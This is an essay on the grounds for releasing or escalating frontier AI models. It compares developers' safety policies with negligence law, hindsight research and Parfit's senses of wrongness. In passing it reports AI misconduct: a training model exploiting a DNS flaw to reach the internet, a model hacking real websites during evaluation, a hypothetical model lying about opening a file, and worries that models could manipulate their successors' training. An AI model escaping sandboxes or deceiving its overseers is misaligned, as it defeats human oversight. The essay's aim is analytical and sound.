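# Facts known beforehand and evaluators' judgement as grounds for releasing or escalating advanced AI models

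## How a model is cleared, held back or escalated

Advanced AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, including work their developers did not plan for. Some of that work could be dangerous, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. The companies that build these models therefore test them and decide, several times in the life of each model, who may use it and under what safeguards. No settled doctrine defines what counts as a good enough ground for such a decision. Partial answers appear in the companies' own policies, AI statutes, the law of negligence and research on expert judgement.

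Deployment means making a model available to the developer's staff (internal deployment) or to outsiders (external deployment). Escalation means placing a model under stricter safeguards, or referring a concern about it to a higher decision-maker. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stricter safeguards.

A company can decide whether to clear, hold back or escalate a model by a criterion it wrote before seeing any evidence about the model, such as a maximum score on a test of hacking skill. Or it can rely on the judgement of the evaluators who test and review the model, with no written criterion dictating the answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, seems to allow for both. He asks for testing requirements in law, and also treats safety as depending on whether developers will hold a model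 back "when something looks wrong".

### From training to public release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) has separate parts on research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the danger and the evidence change from stage to stage.

While a model is still in training, the concern is that it could escape. OpenAI now trains its most capable models in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) without live internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's post. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that the system cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

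Much of the evidence at this point can come from automated evaluations, which are sets of test problems that software runs and scores. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needs them because it improves its models often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep up. Experts still do slower "deep dives" to check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

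A model's failure can also be evident without a test score. On September 20, 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

Deciding whether a training run may continue is becoming a formal step. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to ready models for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A month later, OpenAI's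 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

During internal deployment, before any customer has used the model, OpenAI's staff can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. The sandbox is no longer the main safeguard, and IT之家 describes a shift towards alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), system-level protections and real-time monitoring. Reviewers look in particular for attempts to get round restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

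Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives another reason to take internal deployment seriously. A model used heavily inside an AI company might have the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety. A mistake at internal deployment could then make the grounds for later decisions unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly has a section on review before internal deployment and an appendix on how the company monitors internal use.

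Before releasing a model externally, developers also consider what strangers might do with it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, the company promises to use classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges) and to keep testing them through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find a way through). Experts testing a model by hand can find faults that nobody thought to include in an automated test.

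A developer may also offer the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Such a trial is good at measuring common outcomes, such as whether people like the answers, but it will probably miss a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million. When OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it had encouraging results from such a trial and misgivings from some testers.

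The last kind of evidence is the outside report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 16, 2026, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives their assignments:

- Apollo Research examines whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
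- Goodfire analyses models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

How much these assessors can find out is in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no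 standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction matters less for tests, which an assessor with model checkpoints and source code can rerun, than for an engineer's half-formed worry, which is more likely to come out in an unplanned conversation.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

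Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders from several departments, receives a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The first assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the second describes the protections and how well they work. The group estimates the remaining risk and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that this committee would become an independent body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter.

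Much of this may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. There is also some doubt about who prepares the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

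Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. Their decision is final. They send it, with the report and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the company's management.

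The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after the officers have made it. However, both must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that the risk from Anthropic's models is relatively low given the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements when a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic's rule seems the stronger check because it involves people who did not make the original decision.

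Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so a release often falls between two of them. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model during that time.

Anthropic's employees can also raise concerns by anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the policy. At least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's line of command can receive these reports, or a board member can if the complaint is about that officer. The company promises to tell the board promptly once it has substantiated a breach that involves a material safety risk. This route is meant for breaches of the policy, not for a tester's concern that a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed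 the procedure.

### Rules, reasons and beliefs

People who argue about whether a release was justified often treat three separate questions as one: whether the company fixed its criterion before the evidence came in, whether it can state its ground as facts that another person could check, and whether it requires the decision-maker to hold only an honest belief or one that a reasonable person would have held.

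An invented case shows that the answers can differ. In March, a company wrote down a rule that it would release a model only if the model solved fewer than 30 of 100 hacking tasks. In June, its new model solved 24, and the officer in charge released it. The company set the criterion before it had the evidence, and a colleague can recount the score.

Suppose instead that the company had not written down a limit in March. The officer sees the score of 24, thinks it over and sets the limit at 30. The score is as easy to check as before, but nobody can tell whether she would have set the limit at 40 if the model had solved 35.

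Or suppose that in March the company wrote a different rule, that it would release the model if three senior testers were all comfortable with it after a week of use. In June all three are, but none of them can say anything more specific. This rule, too, came before the evidence. A colleague can confirm that the testers said they were comfortable, but the testers have offered no facts about the model itself.

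Under any of the rules above, including the one about the testers' comfort, the company can apply either a subjective or an objective standard to the officer's belief. Suppose that, under the original rule and with the score of 24, 15 of the test runs crashed before the model had begun and the software counted them as failures. The officer did not open the logs, which recorded the crashes, and she honestly believed that the model had passed. Under a subjective standard, under which only honest belief matters, her decision stands. Under an objective standard, it depends on whether a reasonable person in her position would have opened the logs. In each case the company should consider what she knew or could have found out in June, regardless of what happened after the release.

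*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management, in which an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept and later compares the risk it finds with those criteria. The paper also points to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which makes such criteria hard to write. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

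One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the difference. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly gain would become 81-fold. On November 2, 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10 it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that only a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

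Zinner sees no contradiction, since one judgement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The criterion was written down before the decision, although Anthropic had revised it earlier in the year. But the decision was based on a forecast, so an outsider with access to the underlying figures could check them but could not yet check whether the forecast was right. Escalating on a forecast may be sensible, because a company that waits until it observes acceleration may build its safeguards too late. It would be much more worrying to release a model based on a forecast that it will be harmless.

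Anthropic's policy mixes an objective standard with a subjective one. The company must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, so that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. That wording is objective, but the decision rests on the judgement of any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust.

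## Objective and subjective reasonableness, and the problem of hindsight

English judges had to choose between the two standards in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. For five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire, although opinions on the danger differed. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down he said "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the hay, but the stack caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney. The flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

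The trial judge told the jury to compare Menlove with a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that he should not have to pay for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". They also argued that the prudent-man test was too uncertain. Chief Justice Tindal replied that individual judgement is even more uncertain, "as variable as the length of the foot", and that juries had always managed to apply the prudent-man test.

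A subjective standard might not have saved Menlove either, since one of the judges thought it obvious that he had been thinking of his insurance when he said he would chance it. But to decide that, a court has to work out what was in Menlove's mind, whereas witnesses could describe the hay and the warnings. The insurance also reduced what a fire would cost Menlove, but not the danger to Vaughan's cottages. An AI developer is in a similar position when it earns money from a release and strangers bear much of the possible harm, so its honest belief that the model is safe is weaker evidence.

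A fair objection to the objective standard is that some people cannot meet it. That seems harsh on an unintelligent landowner, but it is less harsh on a company that chose to build a dangerous product and can hire people who understand it.

### Experts and their peers

An ordinary prudent person would not know how to test a model for hacking skill, so an evaluator has to be compared with other experts. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Doctors at the time disagreed about both relaxants and restraint. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors would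 have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

This is generous to defendants, and its obvious weakness is that a whole profession can share a bad habit. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) dealt with that problem. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had two attacks of breathing trouble in hospital, and the doctor called by the nurse did not come. He then stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come, but argued that the doctor called would not have inserted a breathing tube anyway, and that not inserting one would have been proper practice.

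The experts disagreed about the tube. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept a body of expert opinion merely because it exists. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion that stands up to logical analysis. He thought a court would rarely find that they had failed to do this. He found no such failure in this case, and the family lost.

In one of the precedents he relied on, from Hong Kong, a solicitor paid over a client's money in return for another solicitor's promise to send the property documents later, and the other solicitor disappeared with the money. Almost all solicitors there followed this practice, but the court held it negligent because the risk was plain and easy to avoid. The American judge Learned Hand had reached a similar result in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they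 had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand did not accept this as an excuse, since a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

If three of four leading AI developers release models based on automated tests alone, the fourth could cite their practice under *Bolam* to defend doing the same. *Bolitho* would also require it to show that somebody had considered what automated tests miss and had a sensible reason to accept the gap. This additional requirement matters more in AI than in medicine because the developers are few, compete with each other, and each gain if the accepted practice is cheap.

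The peers need not be competitors, though. The research organisation METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Under *Bolam*, one dissenting body of experts does not make a decision negligent. But METR objected to the quality of the support, which is closer to what a court would examine under *Bolitho*.

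### Facts, hunches and honest mistakes

Unlike negligence law, police law explicitly requires the person who acts to be able to say why. In October 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window, looking in and returning to confer, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down the clothing of one of them, John Terry, and found a pistol.

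The US Supreme Court upheld the search in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Chief Justice Warren wrote that an officer must be able to justify the intrusion with "specific and articulable facts" and rational inferences from them, not just a "hunch". A court then considers whether the facts available at the moment of the search would have led a person of reasonable caution to think it appropriate. The officer's good faith alone does not justify the search.

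McFadden could not say exactly why he had first noticed the men. He testified that "they didn't look right to me". That impression led him to keep watching, and he then saw things that he could describe to a court. A tester who says that a model feels evasive has only an impression, as McFadden did at first. If she reports that in seven of 40 conversations the model denied having opened a file that it had just opened, a colleague can check her count against the logs.

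Many legal tests are hybrids that require a belief to be both honest and reasonable. A police shooting in England shows how much the choice of test can matter. In January 1998 police officer Christopher Sherwood shot James Ashley dead during a raid on Ashley's flat. Ashley was naked and unarmed. At Sherwood's murder trial, an honest belief that he was in danger could be a defence even if it was unreasonable, and the court acquitted him. Ashley's family also brought a civil claim. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008) the House of Lords held that in a civil case the mistaken belief must have been reasonable as well as honest. The judges explained that criminal law serves to punish people, whereas civil law has to balance one person's freedom to act on a mistake against another's right not to suffer for it.

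A release decision seems closer to the civil case, since the main concern is usually protecting the people the model might harm, not punishing an officer. The hybrid test would catch the officer in the earlier hypothetical, who honestly believed her model had passed but had not opened the logs that recorded the crashed test runs. It would also catch an officer whose file looks adequate but who privately thinks the model is dangerous. A purely objective test could miss him if he never recorded his reasons in the file.

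### Whose estimate of the risk counts

A reasonable person does not take every precaution, so the objective standard needs some account of how much care is enough. Hand offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with a cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after it had been away for 21 hours. Hand proposed that an owner owes a precaution when

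B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens.

Suppose that delaying a release would cost a developer $20 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss, P × L, is $50 million, which exceeds the cost of the delay, so the developer owes the delay. If the developer's own estimate of the chance is 0.2%, P × L is $10 million and the developer does not owe it. The break-even point is $20 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.4%. The duty to delay therefore depends on whether the estimate is above or below 0.4%, and the evidence may not be good enough to tell.

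P must be the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. If the delay would only reduce the chance of harm from 1% to 0.8%, it is worth $10 million and the developer has no duty to delay, even though the total risk is large.

Under a subjective standard, the developer's own P counts, so a developer that avoids looking for bad news can sincerely believe in a low P. Under an objective standard, P is the estimate that a reasonable developer would have reached with the evidence it had or should have gathered. This is better, but it doesn't settle how to combine differing estimates. Suppose five competent assessors put the chance at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. The developer may release the model if it uses the median, 0.2%, but must wait if it uses the mean, 1%. If the five opinions deserve equal weight, the mean is the right figure for an expected loss, so the developer cannot dismiss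 the most worried assessor as an outlier, though it can try to find out whether she has made a mistake.

The formula can also create a duty to investigate, even using the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose its figure of 0.2% comes from thinking that there is a 20% chance that the model carries a 1% risk and an 80% chance that it carries none. A further test, costing $1 million, would show which is true. Releasing without the test has an expected cost of $10 million. With the test, the developer pays $1 million and has a 20% chance of needing a delay that costs another $20 million, so the expected cost is $5 million. A developer that honestly believes the risk is 0.2% therefore has a duty to run the test, though not to delay the release on that estimate alone. The same reasoning applies to the officer in the earlier example, who could have opened the logs with almost no effort.

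The question of whose foresight counts came up in *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856). One of the most severe frosts ever known had pushed out a fire plug on a water company's main, and a householder sued. One of the judges asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident. "A scientific man could have foreseen it," the householder's lawyer answered. The company still won, because the court thought a prudent company would not have planned for so extreme a frost. An AI developer would find the lawyer's answer harder to rebut, because it employs scientists to foresee such accidents, and under *Bolam* a court would compare them with others who have the same skills.

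Companies do make judgements of this kind. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from each of its priority threats as low. For one of those threats, new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, the rating was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic also concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do various beneficial things.

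When the possible loss is that large, calling its probability "low" does not settle much. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the cost of that pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. The $20 million delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of such a loss by even one in 800,000. The company's benefits may well be large too, but a reader cannot check its conclusion without some idea of the P and L behind it, and both are the company's own estimates.

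### Judging a decision after the event

In 1947 two patients in an English hospital were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody in the profession seems to have appreciated this danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal rejected the patients' claim in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Lord Denning refused to "look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles" and judged the hospital by what was known at the time of the accident. He added that a hospital that went on storing ampoules in this way once the danger was known would be negligent.

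People find it hard to set aside their knowledge of an outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had participants read about historical episodes and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. One group of participants decided at an imaginary administrative hearing whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged a riverside property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. At the hearing, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% at the trial found the city negligent. Participants at the trial also gave higher estimates of how likely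 the flood had been.

A third group also judged the city after the flood, but they were warned about hindsight and encouraged to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these, 56% found the city negligent, so the warning made practically no difference. Sympathy for the flooded owner may explain some of the gap between the hearing and the trial, but it less easily explains the higher probability estimates.

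Professionals may resist hindsight better in some settings. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) gave American judges descriptions of police searches. Some judges decided in advance whether the police had grounds to search, and others decided after learning that the search had found something. Knowing the outcome affected the judges' estimates of probability but had little effect on their rulings. This may be because judges can compare the facts with a large body of previous decisions about what counts as good grounds for a search, instead of relying on their own sense of the odds. People who review AI releases do not yet have a comparable body of decisions to draw on.

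People make a related error even when they know the probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described decisions to students and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one. In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and lengthen his life, but which kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was about 0.85 when the patient lived and about zero when he died. Both versions stated the 8% risk, so the students did not need to estimate it. When asked, participants generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found a larger difference than the original.

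So it helps if a developer writes down its estimate of the risk before a release, because a reviewer cannot then inflate that estimate without noticing. But this addresses only the bias that Kamin and Rachlinski measured. To avoid the bias that Baron and Hershey found, the reviewer would have to read the file without knowing how the release went. That is impractical after a famous disaster but quite possible for ordinary decisions, particularly if the company mixes files from releases that caused trouble with files from releases that did not.

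A bad outcome can be evidence of a bad process, so reviewers shouldn't ignore outcomes altogether. Suppose 90% of a company's assessment teams are careful, and one in 1,000 of the models they approve causes serious harm. The other 10% are careless, and one in 20 of their approved models does. If a model causes serious harm and we know nothing else about the team that approved it, the chance that the team was careless rises from 10% to about 85%. If the model causes no serious harm, the chance falls only to about 9.6%. Serious harm is therefore a very good reason to review the team's file, while its absence is almost no evidence that the team worked well. Once a reviewer has read the file, the outcome should count for much less, because the reviewer can see directly how careful the team was.

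In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic also said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The Next Web took this to mean that the company was responding to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

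The incidents, however, seem to be new evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three cases in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. If a safety argument assumes that someone would have noticed misbehaviour, a failure to notice it weakens the argument, even if every step still looks sound. Raising the rating was therefore a proper response to new evidence. Whether the February rating was reasonable at the time is a separate question, which depends on what Anthropic could have found then by checking its logs.

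### Three ways for a release to be wrong

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the distinctions these cases rely on in *On What Matters* (2011), which separates three senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming that what the available evidence gives the person decisive reason to believe is true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming that the person's actual beliefs are true.

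An objective legal standard corresponds roughly to the evidence-relative sense, and a subjective one to the belief-relative sense. People who judge a decision by its results are close to using the fact-relative sense. Three invented releases show how these can come apart:

| Release | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests thoroughly and finds no danger, but a user discovers an attack that nobody could have anticipated and causes great harm | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
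| The officer ignores the crashed tests and honestly thinks the model safe, and it happens to be harmless | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| The evidence shows that the model is safe, but the officer thinks it will probably kill people and releases it anyway, and it is harmless | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

The careless release that goes well is probably the most important case for anyone who runs a release process, because nobody complains about it. The officer learns that she can skip the logs, and may do so again with a more dangerous model. The careful release that goes badly will get far more attention, although the company may have little to correct except its ignorance of that one attack.

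A decision can also be right on the evidence even when everyone knows in advance that another option would turn out better. In an example Parfit took from the philosopher Donald Regan, rising water has trapped 100 miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers have no idea which. Closing one floodgate saves everyone if the miners are in A and nobody if they are in B. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves 90 wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know that one of the other two would save more people.

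A limited release to a few thousand users can be like the third gate. If the model is harmless, the developer has kept it from everyone else for no benefit, and if it is dangerous, the developer should not have released it at all. The limited release will always look like a mistake in hindsight, but that is not a criticism of it.

The phrase "available evidence" in Parfit's scheme is ambiguous. It could mean what was on the officer's desk, what was somewhere in the company's systems, or what a month of further testing would have shown. The Hand formula gives a rough test, under which evidence counts as available if the burden of getting it would have been less than the expected benefit of having it.

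Anthropic's August report also contains a standard that refers to a reasonable person but is fact-relative. In the definition that thezvi quotes, a model's computation is misaligned if, among other conditions, "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical or clearly objectionable. That understanding may come from tools that do not exist yet. The standard is a sensible way to define a property of a model, since a model can have flaws that nobody has detected, but it would be a poor way to judge the officer who released the model, because nobody has the full understanding it assumes.

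### Two clauses of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic may start using a model internally between two of its risk reports. For models whose risks it has to cover, Anthropic promises that the next report will discuss how it decided to use them internally and whether those decisions "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information" that has emerged since.

This wording could mean that the company reassesses whether its decision was reasonable when it was made, using new information only to establish what the company could have known then. It could also mean that the company considers whether it would make the same decision today. The two readings give different answers for the hospital in Lord Denning's case, whose storage of the ampoules was reasonable in 1947 but indefensible in 1954.

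The difference could matter for a model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally. thezvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time.

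METR's finding is noteworthy new information, but METR reached it using extensive non-public data from Anthropic. If the important data already existed in July, Anthropic could have drawn the same conclusion then, and the finding is relevant to whether its July assessment was reasonable. If the data came later, the finding is relevant only to what the company should do now. The July decision could also have been reasonable even with the threshold crossed, given METR's view that the risk was low. Anthropic could avoid the ambiguity by stating separately what was reasonable then and what it would do now, and by giving the date on which it obtained each important piece of evidence.

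The policy's other clause about reasonableness is the redaction test, one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. The company itself judges what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. The test is whether a reader of the public version could meaningfully assess the company's conclusions, whatever the reason for a redaction. A redaction that protects the public or a trade secret can be justified and still make the report significantly redacted. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has defended redactions in a related document, METR's wider study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but he thought that publishing the details would expose commercial secrets and give other developers a guide to going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating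 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The same defence of redactions in a risk report would be a good answer to someone who wanted to see the details, but it would not affect whether the report counts as significantly redacted.

Real external safety researchers are available to consult. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what the company removed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the redactions in the wider study included some of the findings which "most informed our conclusions about risk". This suggests that a company's officers and an outside researcher could honestly disagree about whether the August risk report itself was significantly redacted, though it does not prove that it was.

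The other condition for the review also depends on the company's own conclusion. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. After reading METR's study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the part of that threshold about dramatic acceleration. Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold, as Zinner discusses, but this does not quite settle whether the review is now compulsory. Read literally, the policy might still not require one, because the duty applies only when a report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic has declared only that its overall progress meets the threshold. A more natural reading is that the duty now applies to the next report, since the policy states that the threshold is meant to define which models are highly capable.

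This arrangement has some checks. Any one of the officers, the board or the trust can find a report significantly redacted, so a single worried person or body is apparently enough. The trust can also request an external review whether or not the duty applies, though thezvi noted in August that it had not done so for the August report. At least 200 employees see the full version and can object. In a full review, at least one outside reviewer must see each section, and the reviewers comment publicly on both the redactions and the risks. METR's November review covered one section of the August report, so it was not a full review.

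Even so, the clause leaves the company's officers to apply an objective test, and nobody outside the company can overrule their decision. McFadden also decided for himself in the street, but a judge later examined his reasons. Without a similar outside review, the test may in practice become whether the officers honestly think a reasonable researcher would be satisfied.

### What the law does not supply

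Negligence law mostly works after the harm, by letting victims claim compensation. The prospect of a claim gives a developer a reason to be careful only if somebody could sue it and it could pay. A catastrophe might cost far more than the company is worth, in which case its own expected loss is much smaller than P × L. The Hand formula still describes the care the company owes, but the threat of a lawsuit no longer gives it enough reason to take that care.

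A court also sees few careless releases that go well, because a negligence claim requires damage. If a company likewise reviewed only its disasters, that choice of cases would make hindsight hardest to avoid.

These concepts depend on things that AI developers often lack. *Bolam* requires a profession with settled bodies of opinion, but Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without stable scientific consensus. The Hand formula requires an estimate of P, which is feasible for barges that break loose every winter but very difficult for a kind of accident that has never happened. The word "reasonable" also has a less definite meaning and less force in a voluntary policy than in court, where judges have applied it to thousands of sets of facts and can order the loser to pay. Some AI statutes also use the word, and courts or regulators may eventually define it more precisely in that context.

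*Terry* is perhaps the easiest of these cases to misapply. The Supreme Court required specific facts to protect people from the police, who could otherwise search anyone they felt uneasy about. A model has no comparable right to be left alone, so if a company required testers to produce specific facts before it would even delay a release, the rule would mainly protect the company's schedule. The decision to release is the closer parallel to a police search, because it exposes other people to a risk they did not choose. The company officer who wants to release the model should therefore have to point to specific facts.

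## What AI laws and codes require of the decision

A law can control the release of a model by setting a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care. It can instead require the developer to set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, or only to publish and follow a safety framework. Legislators in California and New York first tried to set a standard of conduct, but both states' laws now mainly require developers to publish and follow a framework. Illinois has added an audit to these requirements. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring criteria set in advance.

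### The standards of conduct that did not survive

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied an objective standard to the release itself. Before releasing one of the largest models, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

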